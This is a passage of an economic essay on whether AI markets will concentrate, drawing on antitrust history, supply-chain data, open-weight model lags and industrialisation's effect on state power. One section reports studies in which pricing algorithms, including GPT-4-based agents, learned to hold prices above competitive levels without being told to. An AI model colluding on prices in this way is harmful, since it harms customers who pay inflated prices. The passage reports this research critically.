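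In *How Antitrust Enforcement Can Spur Innovation*, Watzinger, Fackler and colleagues (2020) compared how much other inventors built on these Bell patents with how much they built on similar patents from other owners. The similar patents show roughly what would have happened without the decree. According to their 2017 working paper, invention based on Bell's patents rose by 17%, and young, small companies accounted for most of the increase.

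The increase was lasting, but it appeared only outside telecommunications, so the remedy failed in the market that had prompted the lawsuit. A likely reason is that Bell still bought most of its equipment from its own subsidiary, Western Electric. A competitor could use Bell's patents to build a better telephone switch but would have had few customers besides Bell. The decree also kept Bell out of most other businesses. This may have encouraged inventors in those fields, which makes the effect of the free licences harder to isolate.

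Bell's control of the telephone network ended only in 1984, when another antitrust settlement broke up the company. Martin Watzinger and Monika Schnitzer found that telecommunications patenting by American inventors then rose by 19%, mostly at companies with no connection to Bell. Opening Bell's patents had thus done little for its direct competitors while Bell still controlled their access to customers.

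### What the cases predict for a new technology

A large number of firms in a technology's early years is weak evidence that the market will stay competitive. The car industry had 272 firms 14 years after it began and took another 32 years to shrink to nine. Concentration is more likely if research is more profitable for large producers, or if rivals cannot reach customers without building an expensive system of their own. A merged firm that gains neither advantage is unlikely to dominate for long.

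A financial crash could speed up concentration, as the depression of the 1890s did by setting off the merger wave. Wheeler (2026) warns in *How an AI bust can make Big AI bigger* that dominant AI companies could absorb their rivals after a railway-style bust. The American record suggests that such purchases would matter most if they gave the buyers control of something new entrants could not replace, such as the ore U.S. Steel controlled.

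A few companies can make a technology that many others use. General Electric and Westinghouse supplied much of America's electrical equipment, but factories and workshops of every size bought electric motors. Even if only a few companies made the best AI models, the history of electricity does not show whether AI would concentrate the industries that use it.

The cases also don't show whether customers would gain or lose. Beef, oil and cars all became cheaper as a few firms took over, but nobody can observe what prices would have been with more competitors and the same technology. Antitrust law could change the outcome, though it has worked slowly. Standard Oil was dominant for about 30 years before the Supreme Court broke it up, and Bell's break-up came 35 years after the government sued it in 1949.

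## Whether AI markets will end with a few firms

AI products depend on a chain of suppliers. The Dutch company ASML builds the machines that print the most advanced chips. Nvidia designs most AI chips, and TSMC of Taiwan manufactures them and joins them to fast memory. Amazon, Microsoft and Google install the chips in data centres and rent out computing time. Developers such as OpenAI and Anthropic use that computing time to train and run models, and many other firms build the models into applications such as coding tools and customer-service chatbots.

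### Concentration along the supply chain

*Artificial Intelligence*, the paper on chokepoints, measures concentration at most of these stages with the Herfindahl–Hirschman index. American agencies consider a market highly concentrated if it scores above 1,800. Dividing 10,000 by the score gives the number of equal-sized firms that would produce it.

| Stage | Largest suppliers | Index | Equivalent number of equal firms |
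|---|---|---|---|
| Machines for printing advanced chips | ASML, 100% | 10,000 | 1.0 |
| Advanced chip packaging | TSMC, 90% | 8,100 | 1.2 |
| High-bandwidth memory | Largest of three firms, 57% | 4,174 | 2.4 |
| Chip design software | Three firms, 74% | 2,030 | 4.9 |
| Cloud computing | Three firms, 63% | 1,410 | 7.1 |
| Use of AI models | Largest firm, 19% | 1,149 | 8.7 |

The paper gives no index for AI chips themselves, but one firm sells about 86% of them, so the index is at least 7,396. Concentration is therefore highest among suppliers of equipment and chips, but most public debate is about model developers.

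The low score for models may not reflect the whole market, because it is based on data from OpenRouter, a service that passes customers' requests to models from many companies. Its customers are probably more willing than most to switch models. Chinese developers accounted for about 66% of use there in July 2026, while OpenAI and Anthropic were together earning more than $100 billion a year. If two firms each had 40% of the industry's revenue, the index would be at least 3,200.

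### Why the number of firms may stay small

Economists who expect few developers to survive argue that competing costs more as the market grows, that being ahead helps a firm get further ahead, and that rivals cannot copy what the leader has. Rising costs alone could limit the market to a few firms, but the leader might keep changing. A lasting leader is likely only if its lead also helps it get further ahead or is hard to copy.

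The economist John Sutton explained the effect of rising costs in a 1991 book, *Sunk Costs and Market Structure*. In a simple version of the model, customers spend a total of *S* on a product whatever its price, and *N* identical firms each choose how much to sell. Each firm's profit margin is then 1/*N* of its price. Since each firm sells *S*/*N*, it earns *S*/*N*² before paying the sunk cost of entry, *F*. Firms enter until these earnings only just cover that cost:

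*S*/*N*² = *F*, so *N* = √(*S*/*F*)

With sales of 100 and an entry cost of 10, about three firms survive. If sales quadruple to 400, about six survive. But if the entry cost also quadruples, to 40, the number stays at about three.

Sutton's main point was that firms in some industries choose to raise *F*. A salt producer gains little by spending more on research when the market grows, because salt is much the same whoever makes it. But a better AI model can win customers from every rival, and those customers bring in more sales in a larger market. *Concentrating Intelligence* (Korinek and Vipra, 2024) cites an estimate that spending on computing power for frontier models roughly tripled each year for about 15 years. If entry costs tripled every year while sales only doubled, the number of firms the market could support would fall by about 18% a year. Korinek and Vipra do not know whether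 entry costs or sales will grow faster.

Price wars would reduce the number further. The formula assumes that two firms can both earn a decent margin, but in a price war both may fail to recover their entry costs. Korinek and Vipra noted in 2024 that AI prices barely covered the cost of running the models. Low prices can therefore reflect strong competition that later leaves fewer firms, as happened among American nail makers in the 1890s.

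### How a lead could feed on itself

Digital platforms such as search engines and social networks are a recent precedent. Many firms entered, most lost money for years, and one or a few survived to earn large profits. Korinek and Vipra attribute this "tipping" to economies of scale and scope, network effects, data from users, and customers' reluctance to switch.

Scale matters at least as much for AI models, because a developer can spread the cost of training over customers in every industry. Network effects are much weaker, because someone who uses ChatGPT gains little when a neighbour joins. Conversations with users provide training data but are not the main source of better models. The economist Joshua Gans has also shown that learning from users can help a lagging firm more than the leader if extra data soon becomes less useful.

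Using AI to build better AI could also concentrate the market, in a way that had no close equivalent among platforms. A developer with the best internal model can write code and run experiments faster than its rivals, which helps it build the next model. Its lead could keep growing if progress does not become much harder.

The AI market changes so quickly that confident predictions about it are risky. In September 2023, the paper's first draft described a market in which OpenAI's GPT-4 was well ahead of all other models. By November 2024, 16 developers had models that outperformed the original GPT-4.

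Large technology companies could also gain control by owning several stages of the supply chain. Google designs AI chips, runs a cloud business, trains the Gemini models and puts them into its email and office software. Such a company could deny a rival developer computing power or display the rival's products less prominently. Korinek and Vipra accept that combining stages can also lower prices, because the combined company adds one profit margin instead of two.

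A simple example shows how large this effect can be. Suppose customers buy 12 − *P* units of a service at price *P*, and supplying it costs nothing. If one company had a monopoly on chips and another had a monopoly on models, the chip company would charge the model company 6 per unit, and the model company would charge customers 9 and sell three units. A single company that owned both would charge customers 6 and sell six units. The merger would benefit customers here, but it could hurt them if there had been several model companies and the merged firm stopped supplying chips to the others.

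### What rivals cannot easily copy

The designs behind AI models are hard to keep exclusive. Google researchers published the transformer, the architecture that most language models use, in 2017. Much of the remaining knowledge is more like a craft skill, such as an engineer's sense of which training settings will work. Azoulay and colleagues think this knowledge protects a leading firm better than patents do, but only until enough engineers have learned it and moved to other firms.

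They expect leaders to get more lasting protection from "complementary assets", meaning the other things a firm needs to turn an idea into a product that customers will buy. They list six:

- computing systems for training models
- the capacity to run models for customers
- procedures for safety and governance
- benchmarks and other measures of performance
- large amounts of data that are not public
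- users whose activity helps to improve the model

Eli Lilly and Novo Nordisk still dominated the insulin market more than two decades after important patents had expired, because they had the brands and distribution. Azoulay and colleagues predict something similar for AI, with a few large companies controlling the models and start-ups building applications on top, much as independent developers write apps for Apple's and Google's phones.

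Some of the six assets are harder to obtain than others. A new developer can rent computing power and use public benchmarks, but it cannot buy a decade of private email or an office suite with hundreds of millions of users. Elon Musk's xAI, founded in March 2023, had one of the three highest-ranked models within 17 months. This shows a newcomer could catch up quickly, although xAI had unusually rich backers and access to data from the social network X.

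A large company may also have reasons to help its competitors' rivals. Meta released its Llama models for anyone to download, partly because it earned its money from advertising and lost little by giving models away. Azoulay and colleagues considered such a "rogue" giant the best hope for open competition, though they questioned how long Meta would continue. By late 2026 Chinese developers had become the main source of leading open-weight models, and Amazon had released one called Ergo. Amazon rents out computing power, so it can profit when other people use a free model.

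### What the record to December 2026 shows

The order of the leading developers has changed several times. In November 2024 OpenAI had the highest-ranked model and Anthropic was fourth, behind Google and xAI. On 3 December 2026 Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 led the publicly available models on the index used in Raschka's *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (2026). In late October Google's Gemini 4 Carbon had taken first place on another index from the same testing firm. This turnover counts against the idea that a lead in AI is already strongly self-reinforcing.

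Open-weight models are the most direct test of whether rivals can catch up. Raschka measured how far behind each one was by finding the date when a public closed model had first matched its score. The best open-weight model, Kimi K3.1 Pro from the Chinese developer Moonshot, was 64 days behind when its weights came out on 4 November and 93 days behind by 3 December. Ergo was 175 days behind at its release. Earlier lags included 71 days for Meta's Llama 3.1 and 130 for DeepSeek-R1, so the figures show no clear trend.

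A three-month lag is short compared with the head starts that protected many earlier inventors. But it may understate the leaders' advantage, because they may have stronger models they haven't released. Some followers may also have learned from the leaders' models through distillation, and might not have kept up without it.

OpenAI cut the price of output from its GPT-4 models by 92% in less than 20 months, or at least 78% a year. Cheaper computing and better software would have lowered costs even for a monopoly, so comparing the prices of models with similar abilities is a better test of competition. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) reports that one open-weight model scored two points below Claude Fable 5 on a widely used index and had a list price 30% as high. But list prices are per token, and a cheaper model may need more tokens to finish the same job.

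Customers have continued to pay for the more expensive models. *Are Open Models Catching Up?* (Cloutier, Kan and colleagues, 2026) reports that Anthropic's annualised revenue had passed $65 billion by August 2026. Anthropic and OpenAI together had passed $100 billion only in July, so Anthropic probably earned more than half of the pair's total. At the end of 2023, OpenAI and Microsoft, whose products used OpenAI's models, received 69% of spending on generative AI. Anthropic has since become the leader, but much of the money still goes to two developers.

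The AI market looks more concentrated by revenue than by use. Cloutier and colleagues refer to an "OpenAI-Anthropic duopoly", yet they also report that Fireworks, which runs open-weight models for customers, was processing 40 trillion tokens a day, twice the volume OpenAI's service for developers had handled at the end of March. If cheap models remain good enough for most tasks, the leaders may have to cut their prices, making it harder to recover their research spending.

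Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft and Meta planned roughly $740 billion of capital spending for 2026, up from about $410 billion in 2025. Only part of this is a cost of entering the market for models. Much of it pays for computers that serve existing customers, and a company with spare computers can rent them to others, which it could not do with a failed model.

Training a single frontier model seems to cost much less than outsiders had assumed. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, disclosed that Anthropic had trained most of its 2026 models with no more than 10^26 operations each. A chip that performs 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second would need about 70 million hours to do that many. At $2 an hour, this would cost about $140 million, less than a day of Anthropic's revenue at the August rate. A commenter replying to backslashN (2026), in *backslashN's Shortform*,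 points out that the statement covers most of the year's Claude models, so the largest could have used more.

The cost of entry also includes salaries, failed attempts and the many experiments before the final training run. Kaplan attributes most of the recent growth in capabilities to better algorithms, but still considers compute perhaps the most important resource for AI research. A newcomer with $140 million could therefore afford the final run but would first have to know which model to train. Entry would become much cheaper if the algorithms leaked or a competitor published them.

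The evidence supports the argument that high costs leave room for only a few leading developers, but there is much weaker evidence that one of them will stay ahead.

### If AI takes over AI research

Followers have usually caught up with the leading AI firms within months, but that pattern could break if AI systems start doing most of the research. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* reports that AI systems have begun to automate more of the work of building their successors. However, faster research would not by itself make followers take longer to catch up.

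Suppose every developer passes through the same stages and, at any given stage, gets the same research speedup from its own models as the others did. A follower three months behind then stays three months behind, but as research speeds up, those three months represent a larger difference in ability.

For example, Mozilla estimates that open models trail closed ones by about 4.4 months, and that the length of the tasks closed models can complete doubles every 5.5 months. On these estimates, closed models can handle tasks about 1.7 times as long as open models can (2^(4.4/5.5)). If the doubling time fell to one month and the delay stayed the same, the ratio would be about 21 (2^4.4).

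Whether such a gap would create a monopoly depends on what customers need. Mozilla finds that open and closed models can both do tasks of less than eight hours. A firm that wants summaries of its contracts may not need a better model, while a drug company might pay almost any price for the model most likely to find a new medicine.

The delay would grow if the leader spent its extra revenue on more computing power or kept its best models for its own researchers. It would shrink if others could still obtain the leader's ideas. Automated research might make those ideas harder to obtain, because engineers now carry many of them to new jobs, and a company whose AI systems made the discoveries would need fewer engineers. Open-weight models have not yet started falling further behind over the past two years, but people were still directing the research during that period.

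### What a crash could do

A financial crash could concentrate the AI industry in a few firms even if the technology did not. Wheeler cites the American railways in warning that dominant AI companies might absorb their rivals. Many railways went bankrupt after the Panic of 1873, and J.P. Morgan and other financiers later reorganised them. By the early 1900s, seven financial groups controlled two-thirds of the country's track, according to Princeton CITP's *Why the GenAI Infrastructure Boom May Break Historical Patterns*.

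AI developers that depend on outside investors would be the most exposed. Google and Microsoft could pay for research out of profits from other businesses, and might buy a failing developer's data centres cheaply. The chips in them would lose value within a few years, unlike railway track. A site with an electricity supply could be worth much more than the chips, because a new American power plant typically waits about five years for a connection to the grid. Such sites are the closest equivalent to the iron ore that kept U.S. Steel ahead of its competitors.

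Princeton CITP suggests that open-weight models could become the useful assets left behind by a crash, if regulation supports them. A buyer could not take back weights that others had already downloaded, so other firms could keep building applications with them. Somebody would still have to pay for the next generation of models.

### Who would capture the gains

Even with only a few AI companies, customers could get most of the benefit if competition kept prices low. In *Artificial Intelligence, Competition, and Welfare*, Athey and Scott Morton (2025) model the opposite case, in which a country imports AI from a single foreign seller. The seller can charge a usage fee for each unit of AI and an access fee for the right to use it. The usage fee makes every product more expensive to supply, and the access fee reduces the number of firms that can afford to enter the market.

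In their model, firms sell differentiated products and enter until profits cover only their fixed costs. This gives

number of firms = total spending ÷ (σ × (*F* + φ))

where *F* is a firm's domestic fixed cost, φ is the access fee, and σ measures how readily customers switch between products. If customers spend 1,200, σ is 4 and *F* is 10, there is room for 30 firms. An access fee of 5 cuts the number to 20, and those firms send 100 abroad in fees. Customers have fewer products to choose from, and the country has less income to spend on them.

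Firms will not adopt AI if it costs more than the workers it would replace. Those workers' wages depend on what they could earn elsewhere, so wages in other industries limit the usage fee an AI seller can charge, and the seller usually charges the most it can within that limit. If a regulator caps one fee, the seller can raise the other, so Athey and Scott Morton suggest regulating both. They also suggest helping displaced workers find productive jobs.

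Workers can suffer what Athey and Scott Morton call a "double harm". They may first lose wages when AI becomes cheap enough to replace them, and a later rise in the price of AI could harm them again. A higher price would normally help workers by making human labour competitive again. But if AI has already replaced most skilled staff in an industry, it could shrink the industry and remove the remaining, mainly unskilled jobs as well.

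The economic model describes a possible danger rather than the market of 2026. If customers can switch to a competitor's open-weight model, that limits what any seller can charge. The assumption that profits leave the country also fits a country without its own AI industry much better than it fits the United States.

### Competition among firms that use AI

In most industries AI is a tool that firms buy, as electric motors were, and cheaper tools can help small firms. The International Center for Law & Economics' *AI, Productivity, and Labor Markets* concludes that AI lowers the smallest size at which a business can survive in many markets. Under Sutton's formula, for example, if AI cuts the fixed cost of entry from 10 to 2.5 while sales stay at 100, the number of firms that can survive rises from about three to about six.

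New firms can also organise their work around AI from the start. Chatterji, Rock and Talamàs (2025), in *Transformative AI and Firms*, point out that an established company has to redesign processes that link many departments and take skilled people off current work to do it. Factory owners faced the same difficulty with electric motors. Some technology leaders expect one person with AI workers to build a billion-dollar company. Chatterji and colleagues, one of whom also works for OpenAI, add that others using the same AI are likely to compete with anything a lone founder can build with it.

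Large firms have advantages of their own. They already have customers, and they hold records they can use to adapt a general model to their business. They may also get new models first, as Morgan Stanley and the payments company Stripe did when OpenAI gave them early access to GPT-4. If AI makes products cheap to create but not to advertise, a well-known brand could matter more. Demirer and colleagues found that programmers using AI have released more apps without any rise in total app use.

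Early data are mixed on whether AI concentrates markets. *Competition in the age of AI* (2026), an OECD paper, found no significant increase in market power among firms that adopted older, non-generative kinds of AI. It reports that generative AI offers opportunities to smaller firms but also advantages to firms that were already capable. Firms that patented AI inventions tended to raise their markups faster, and sales tended to be more concentrated in industries where few firms produced the AI inventions. These are correlations, and they may arise partly because successful firms invest more in AI.

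### Pricing algorithms that learn to collude

AI could weaken competition even in a market where many firms use it, if their software learned to keep prices high. Two shops might each earn 5 a week at a high price. A shop that undercuts the other could earn 9 in the first week but only 1 a week during the price war that follows. After three weeks it would have earned 11 instead of 15. Software that learns from such results may stop undercutting without anyone telling it to.

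In 2020 Emilio Calvano and three colleagues used two simulated firms to test whether pricing programs could learn to collude. Each firm used a simple program that tried different prices, recorded its profits and gradually favoured the prices that had earned the most. The programs could not communicate, but they settled on prices well above the competitive level. When the researchers forced one program to cut its price, the other responded with cuts of its own, and after a few rounds both returned to the high price. The programs needed hundreds of thousands of rounds to learn this behaviour, far more than most real markets would allow.

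Language models may need much less practice. In a 2024 experiment by Sara Fish, Yannai Gonczarowski and Ran Shorrer, pricing agents based on GPT-4 quickly reached prices above the competitive level, and small changes in their instructions affected how high the prices went.

The best-known evidence from a real market comes from German petrol stations. In a working paper, Stephanie Assad and colleagues estimated that where two stations competed, profit margins rose by 28% when both adopted pricing software but did not change when only one did. The increase began about a year after adoption, which is consistent with the software needing time to learn. The researchers had no direct records of which stations used the software and inferred it from changes in pricing patterns, which makes the estimate less secure.

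This behaviour is hard to challenge under American law because the Sherman Act forbids agreements to fix prices, and there is no agreement when programs learn separately. The law is easier to apply when competitors share software. In 2024 the US Justice Department sued RealPage, alleging that landlords gave its rent-setting software private data about their rents. A settlement proposed in November 2025 would restrict the software's use of competitors' recent private data. Since January 2026 a California law has specifically banned using a shared pricing algorithm as part of an agreement to restrain trade.

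### Antitrust action on AI

The American case with the clearest consequences for AI was originally about search engines. The government sued Google in October 2020, and Judge Amit Mehta ruled in August 2024 that the company had illegally maintained a monopoly. In September 2025 he refused to make Google sell its Chrome browser, but he barred exclusive distribution contracts, including those for the Gemini chatbot, and ordered Google to share some search data with competitors.

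Wheeler and Baer (2025), in *Google decision demonstrates need to overhaul competition policy for AI era*, responded by calling for a forward-looking policy on AI competition. Baer and Wheeler argue in *Too little, too late* that enforcement after the fact is too slow for technology markets. The Google case supports their argument, since ChatGPT did not exist when the government sued. But early rules can also be wrong. A regulator writing rules in September 2023 might have assumed that OpenAI's lead would last, but a year later it had largely disappeared.

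European authorities have focused on access. In December 2025 the European Commission opened one investigation into whether Meta was unfairly keeping rival chatbots off WhatsApp and another into Google's use of publishers' content for its AI answers.

Partnerships are harder to police than ordinary mergers. In March 2024 Microsoft hired most of the staff of the AI developer Inflection and paid $650 million to license its technology, without buying the company. Britain's competition authority treated this as a merger but allowed it. In 2025 it decided it could not review Microsoft's much larger partnership with OpenAI under its merger rules, because Microsoft did not control OpenAI.

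Korinek and Vipra suggest borrowing a rule from electricity regulation, which bars suppliers from discriminating unfairly between similar customers. The rule would stop an AI developer from giving one bank its newest model and refusing another, but it would do little about the price if both banks had to buy from the same monopoly.

None of these measures reaches the most concentrated stages of the supply chain. American courts can hear cases about foreign firms whose conduct harms competition in the United States, so *Artificial Intelligence* overstates the legal obstacle when it argues that antitrust cannot deal with these stages because the companies are foreign. The larger difficulty is that courts have no competitor to protect, because no other company makes machines that compete with ASML's most advanced ones. Governments have therefore turned to subsidies and export controls.

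## What industrialisation did to the balance of power between states

Governments restrict exports of advanced machines because they expect a technological lead to give them power over other states. Britain banned many such exports during the Industrial Revolution, and by the mid-nineteenth century it was the world's most powerful state. Judging how far industry was responsible requires a measure of power.

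### Measuring power

Total output shows how much a country produces but not how much its government can spare, since a poor country uses most of its output to feed its people. Output per head has the opposite fault, because by that measure alone Switzerland would be a great power. Beckley (2018), in *The Power of Nations*, argues that analysts should subtract a country's liabilities from its assets. Full accounts of this kind don't exist for most of history, so Beckley also uses a shortcut:

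power = total output × output per head

The Lowy Institute's *Economic capability 2035* (2026) applies the formula to forecasts for 2035, although it makes up less than 1% of the institute's index of power.

The formula changes the comparison between Britain and China. Angus Maddison, an economic historian who estimated world output over two thousand years, put China's output in 1820 at 6.3 times Britain's. But China had about 381 million people and Britain 21 million, so on Beckley's formula China was only 2.2 times as powerful. By 1870 Britain's score was 3.2 times China's, even though its economy was still about half as large. If both scores changed at a steady rate between those years, Britain overtook China in about 1840, when the two countries were at war.

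That result fits the war's outcome, but the formula is only a rough guide. It gives output per head the same weight as total output, though there is no theoretical basis for treating the two as equally important. It also leaves out how much of a country's output the government can tax.

### Shares of world output

In 1982 the economic historian Paul Bairoch estimated how much of the world's manufacturing each country did. Macmillan's *The Industrial Revolution and the Global Divide* gives these shares:

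| Share of world manufacturing | 1750 | 1800 | 1860 | 1880 | 1900 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| United Kingdom | 1.9% | 4.3% | 19.9% | 22.9% | 18.5% |
| Rest of Europe | 21.3% | 23.8% | 33.3% | 38.4% | 43.5% |
| United States | 0.1% | 0.8% | 7.2% | 14.7% | 23.6% |
| China | 32.8% | 33.3% | 19.7% | 12.5% | 6.2% |
| India and Pakistan | 24.5% | 19.7% | 8.6% | 2.8% | 1.7% |

Britain's share of world manufacturing rose twelvefold between 1750 and 1880. Bairoch's estimates suggest that people in India and China came to manufacture less than their ancestors had, so India's share did not fall only because Britain made far more cloth. On his index of manufacturing per head, which sets Britain in 1900 at 100, India fell from 7 in 1750 to 1 in 1900 and China from 8 to 3, according to Macmillan's *A History of Western Society*.

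The figures for Asia rest on very little data. *Mughal Decline, Climate Change, and Britain's Industrial Ascent* (Clingingsmith and Williamson, 2005) found only four attempts to measure directly how many Indians worked in industry. One compared a survey of part of Bihar from 1809–13 with the 1901 census, and found that the share of people who depended on industry had fallen from over 21% to under 9%.

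British factories caused only part of the decline. India had already lost a fifth of its share by 1800, before much factory-made cloth reached it. Clingingsmith and Williamson attribute this early loss to the break-up of the Mughal empire and to worsening droughts, which struck about one year in ten around 1735 and two years in five by 1813. Food became more expensive, so employers had to pay higher money wages, and Indian cloth lost its price advantage abroad. After about 1810, the main cause was cheap British yarn and cloth.

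Maddison's estimates cover all output, including farming and services. Dividing each country's figure in *World GDP, 20 Countries and Regional Totals, 0–1998 A.D* by the world total gives these shares:

| Share of world output | 1700 | 1820 | 1870 | 1913 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United Kingdom | 2.9% | 5.2% | 9.1% | 8.3% |
| Rest of western Europe | 19.6% | 18.4% | 24.5% | 25.2% |
| United States | 0.1% | 1.8% | 8.9% | 19.1% |
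| China | 22.3% | 32.9% | 17.2% | 8.9% |
| India | 24.4% | 16.0% | 12.2% | 7.6% |

Broadberry (2020), in *The Industrial Revolution and the Great Divergence*, warns that Maddison's figures before 1870 contain a lot of "guesstimation" and cover only a few benchmark years. Economic historians have replaced some of the guesses. For Britain, they can build estimates from farm accounts, customs records and inventories of dead farmers' property. Where records are scarcer, they infer farm output from incomes and food prices, and other output from the share of people living in towns.

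On Maddison's figures, Britain's share of world output roughly tripled between 1700 and 1870. Forethought's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?*, an essay on whether the country leading in AI could come to dominate the world economy, instead gives an eightfold rise during the Industrial Revolution. Britain's share did rise eightfold, but a footnote to the essay dates that rise, from 1% to 8%, to the four centuries between 1500 and 1900. The share had already grown two and a half times by 1700, before there were any steam engines. The tripling is therefore a fairer estimate of what industrialisation could have done, though even that includes several decades before the Industrial Revolution began.

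### The First Opium War

In 1839 the Chinese official Lin Zexu confiscated and destroyed more than 20,000 chests of opium, which British merchants had been selling in China illegally. Britain sent a fleet the next year to demand compensation and better terms of trade.

Most of Britain's warships in the First Opium War were sailing ships much like those of the Napoleonic Wars, but a few steamers made them far more useful. The *Nemesis*, an iron steamer belonging to the East India Company, needed only about six feet of water and could move against wind and current. In January 1841 it helped to destroy a squadron of Chinese war junks near Canton. The following year steamers towed the sailing ships up the Yangtze, and British troops captured Zhenjiang, where the river meets the canal that carried grain to Beijing. Less than six weeks later, China signed the Treaty of Nanjing. Under the treaty,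 China ceded Hong Kong to Britain, opened five ports to British trade and agreed to pay 21 million silver dollars.

Finance and empire mattered as well as industry. Investors trusted Parliament to raise taxes and repay its loans, so the British government could carry a debt of around twice the national income in the 1820s. The Chinese government taxed a larger economy but took a much smaller share of it. Clingingsmith and Williamson quote an estimate that its land tax was only 5 or 6% of the harvest. India supplied many of Britain's soldiers and grew most of the opium. Britain had built its system of public borrowing and conquered Bengal before it had many factories, so we cannot tell from the war what industry would have achieved alone.

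The military gap grew after 1842 as European armies acquired breech-loading rifles and machine guns. The historian Daniel Headrick reports that Europeans occupied or controlled 35% of the world's land in 1800 and more than 84% in 1914. Better weapons explain only part of that expansion. In much of Africa, for example, European soldiers could not survive in large numbers until quinine protected them from malaria.

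### Why Britain pulled ahead of China

According to *GDP per capita since 1820* (Bolt, Timmer and van Zanden, 2014), the richest countries were about five times as wealthy per head as the poorest in 1820, and more than thirty times as wealthy by 1950. The historian Kenneth Pomeranz popularised the name "the Great Divergence" for this widening gap in a 2000 book, and the Council of Economic Advisers borrowed the phrase for its 2026 paper on AI.

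Pomeranz compared England with the Yangtze Delta, the richest part of China, because an average for all of China would hide the delta's wealth. He argued that the two had similar living standards until about 1800 and that both were running short of land to supply food, fibre, fuel and timber. Britain escaped the shortage by burning coal instead of wood and by importing cotton and sugar from plantations in the Americas that were worked largely by enslaved people. Pomeranz calculated that replacing American cotton with wool in 1830 would have required over 23 million acres of pasture, more than all of Britain's farmland.

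China had plenty of coal too, but most of it lay in the north-west, far from the workshops of the Yangtze delta. British mines also tended to flood, and the first steam engines pumped out the water in places where fuel cost almost nothing.

More recent estimates conflict with Pomeranz's dates. Broadberry compares regions of similar size and finds that the gap opened around 1700. If so, American cotton cannot have started the divergence, because Britain imported very little of it until the end of the eighteenth century. Coal is a more plausible cause, since Londoners were already heating their homes with it in 1700.

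Broadberry stresses that Britain and the Netherlands stopped losing what they had gained, whereas most economies grew for a time and then shrank again. If output per head rises by 1% in half of all years and falls by 1% in the others, it ends up roughly where it began. If the bad years become half as common, average growth is about 0.5% a year, even though the good years are no better than before. This describes how Britain became richer, but it doesn't explain why the bad years became rarer.

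Robert Allen argues that Britain mechanised first because its labour was expensive and its coal was cheap. A machine that costs £20 a year and replaces two spinners is worth buying if each earns £12, but not if each earns £8. Judy Stephenson has since found that London building workers, whose pay is an important part of the wage evidence, earned perhaps 20 to 30% less than the standard figures, because contractors kept some of the money. Joel Mokyr gives more weight to ideas, especially the contact between scientists and an unusually large number of skilled mechanics.

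Transfers from India were too small to have paid for British industry, although other historians argue that colonies did pay for it. Clingingsmith and Williamson cite an estimate that these transfers peaked at about £1 million a year between 1784 and 1792, less than 2% of British industrial output. That figure excludes the profits of slavery in the Americas, which are a separate and larger question.

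Several of these causes probably had to coincide. Chinese miners had dug coal for centuries without building steam engines, while the Dutch had high wages and secure property but little coal.

### Dominating new industries or spreading a technology

George Modelski and William Thompson's leading-sector theory is one explanation of why some industrialising states overtake others. In this theory, a state rises by dominating a few fast-growing new industries, such as cotton or steel, whose high profits pay for its navy and foreign investments until rivals catch up.

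The political scientist Jeffrey Ding disagrees with leading-sector theory in *Technology and the Rise of Great Powers* (2024). He argues that a state rises when a general-purpose technology spreads through its economy faster than through its rivals', wherever the technology was invented. The Foundation for American Innovation's *From Laboratory to Hegemony?* (2024) explains that leading-sector theory expects the largest gains soon after an invention, while Ding expects them decades later. Ding also thinks a state needs a broad supply of competent engineers more than it needs a few brilliant scientists.

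Simple arithmetic supports the emphasis on breadth:

contribution to national productivity growth = share of the economy affected × productivity growth there

An industry that makes up 5% of the economy and improves by 4% a year adds 0.2 percentage points to national growth, half as much as a technology that improves 80% of the economy by 0.5% a year. But a small industry can matter much more in war than it does to output. Germany's chemical industry, for instance, made the nitrates for the country's explosives after the Allied blockade cut off imports in 1914.

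Ding tests the theory on three cases, beginning with Britain's rise over France and the Netherlands. *Tomorrow's Electricity* (Wellisz, 2024) reports that British productivity rose strongly only decades after the spinning jenny, and that textiles accounted for a small part of the gain. Ding credits the spread of machinery and factories across many industries, helped by mechanics' institutes that gave evening lectures to working people. The slow timing matches the evidence on steam power, but the breadth is more doubtful, because Crafts and Harley found that most crafts changed little before 1830. Peter Temin pointed out in a 1997 reply that Britain was exporting many manufactured goods besides cotton and iron, which would be surprising if those other trades had stagnated. Ding's account of Britain depends on Temin being largely right that they had not.

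The second case is how the United States overtook Britain between 1870 and 1914. Germany led in chemistry, and its firms held most of the American dye patents that the US government later seized. Yet American productivity grew faster, which Ding attributes to the use of machine tools and interchangeable parts in many industries. Electricity explains the American rise less well, because the United States had overtaken Britain in manufacturing by 1900, when few American factories had electrified their machinery.

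Population also explains much of the American rise. On Bairoch's index, Americans manufactured only 69% as much per head as the British in 1900, but there were almost twice as many of them. By 1913 they had passed the British per head as well. The United States still had a regular army of only about 100,000 men, so it had not yet turned much of its output into military power.

In the third case, leading-sector theory implied that Japan would overtake the United States, because Japanese firms led the world in consumer electronics and many kinds of computer chip in the 1980s. Instead, Japan's economy stagnated in the 1990s. Ding argues that the United States stayed ahead because its firms used computers across more of the economy, which they could do because American universities trained many more software engineers. But the collapse of Japanese share and land prices after 1990, and the banking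 crisis that followed, would have slowed Japan's growth whatever its firms did with computers.

### The dispute over Ding's theory

*Jeffrey Ding's Technology and the Rise of Great Powers* (Drezner, Wei and colleagues, 2025), published in the journal *Asia Policy*, collects four reviews of Ding's book and his reply. David Kang objects that Japan, with a much smaller population than the United States, was never likely to match the American economy, however well it used computers. Kang overstates the difference in population by giving the United States 350 million people in the 1990s. It had about 250 million in 1990, roughly twice as many as Japan.

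Ding answered that Japan's challenge was real, because in the early 1990s its output per head reached about 85% of the American level and its total output 71%. These two figures must use different methods. Japan had about half as many people as the United States, so 85% of American output per head would give it only about 42% of American total output. The 71% probably values Japanese output at market exchange rates, when the yen was unusually strong. Kang's point is therefore stronger than Ding allows, and Japan's failure to overtake the United States is weaker evidence for the theory than it first appears.

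Xinyue Wei and Etel Solingen ask which kinds of training spread a technology. If good training can be recognised only by seeing that the technology spread, no evidence could disprove the theory. Ding concedes that the book does not specify which kinds, but replies that the institutions change while serving the same function, as evening lectures did in one period and computer science degrees in another. Ding also tested the link between software training and computer use across a larger group of countries, which reduces the problem for that one technology.

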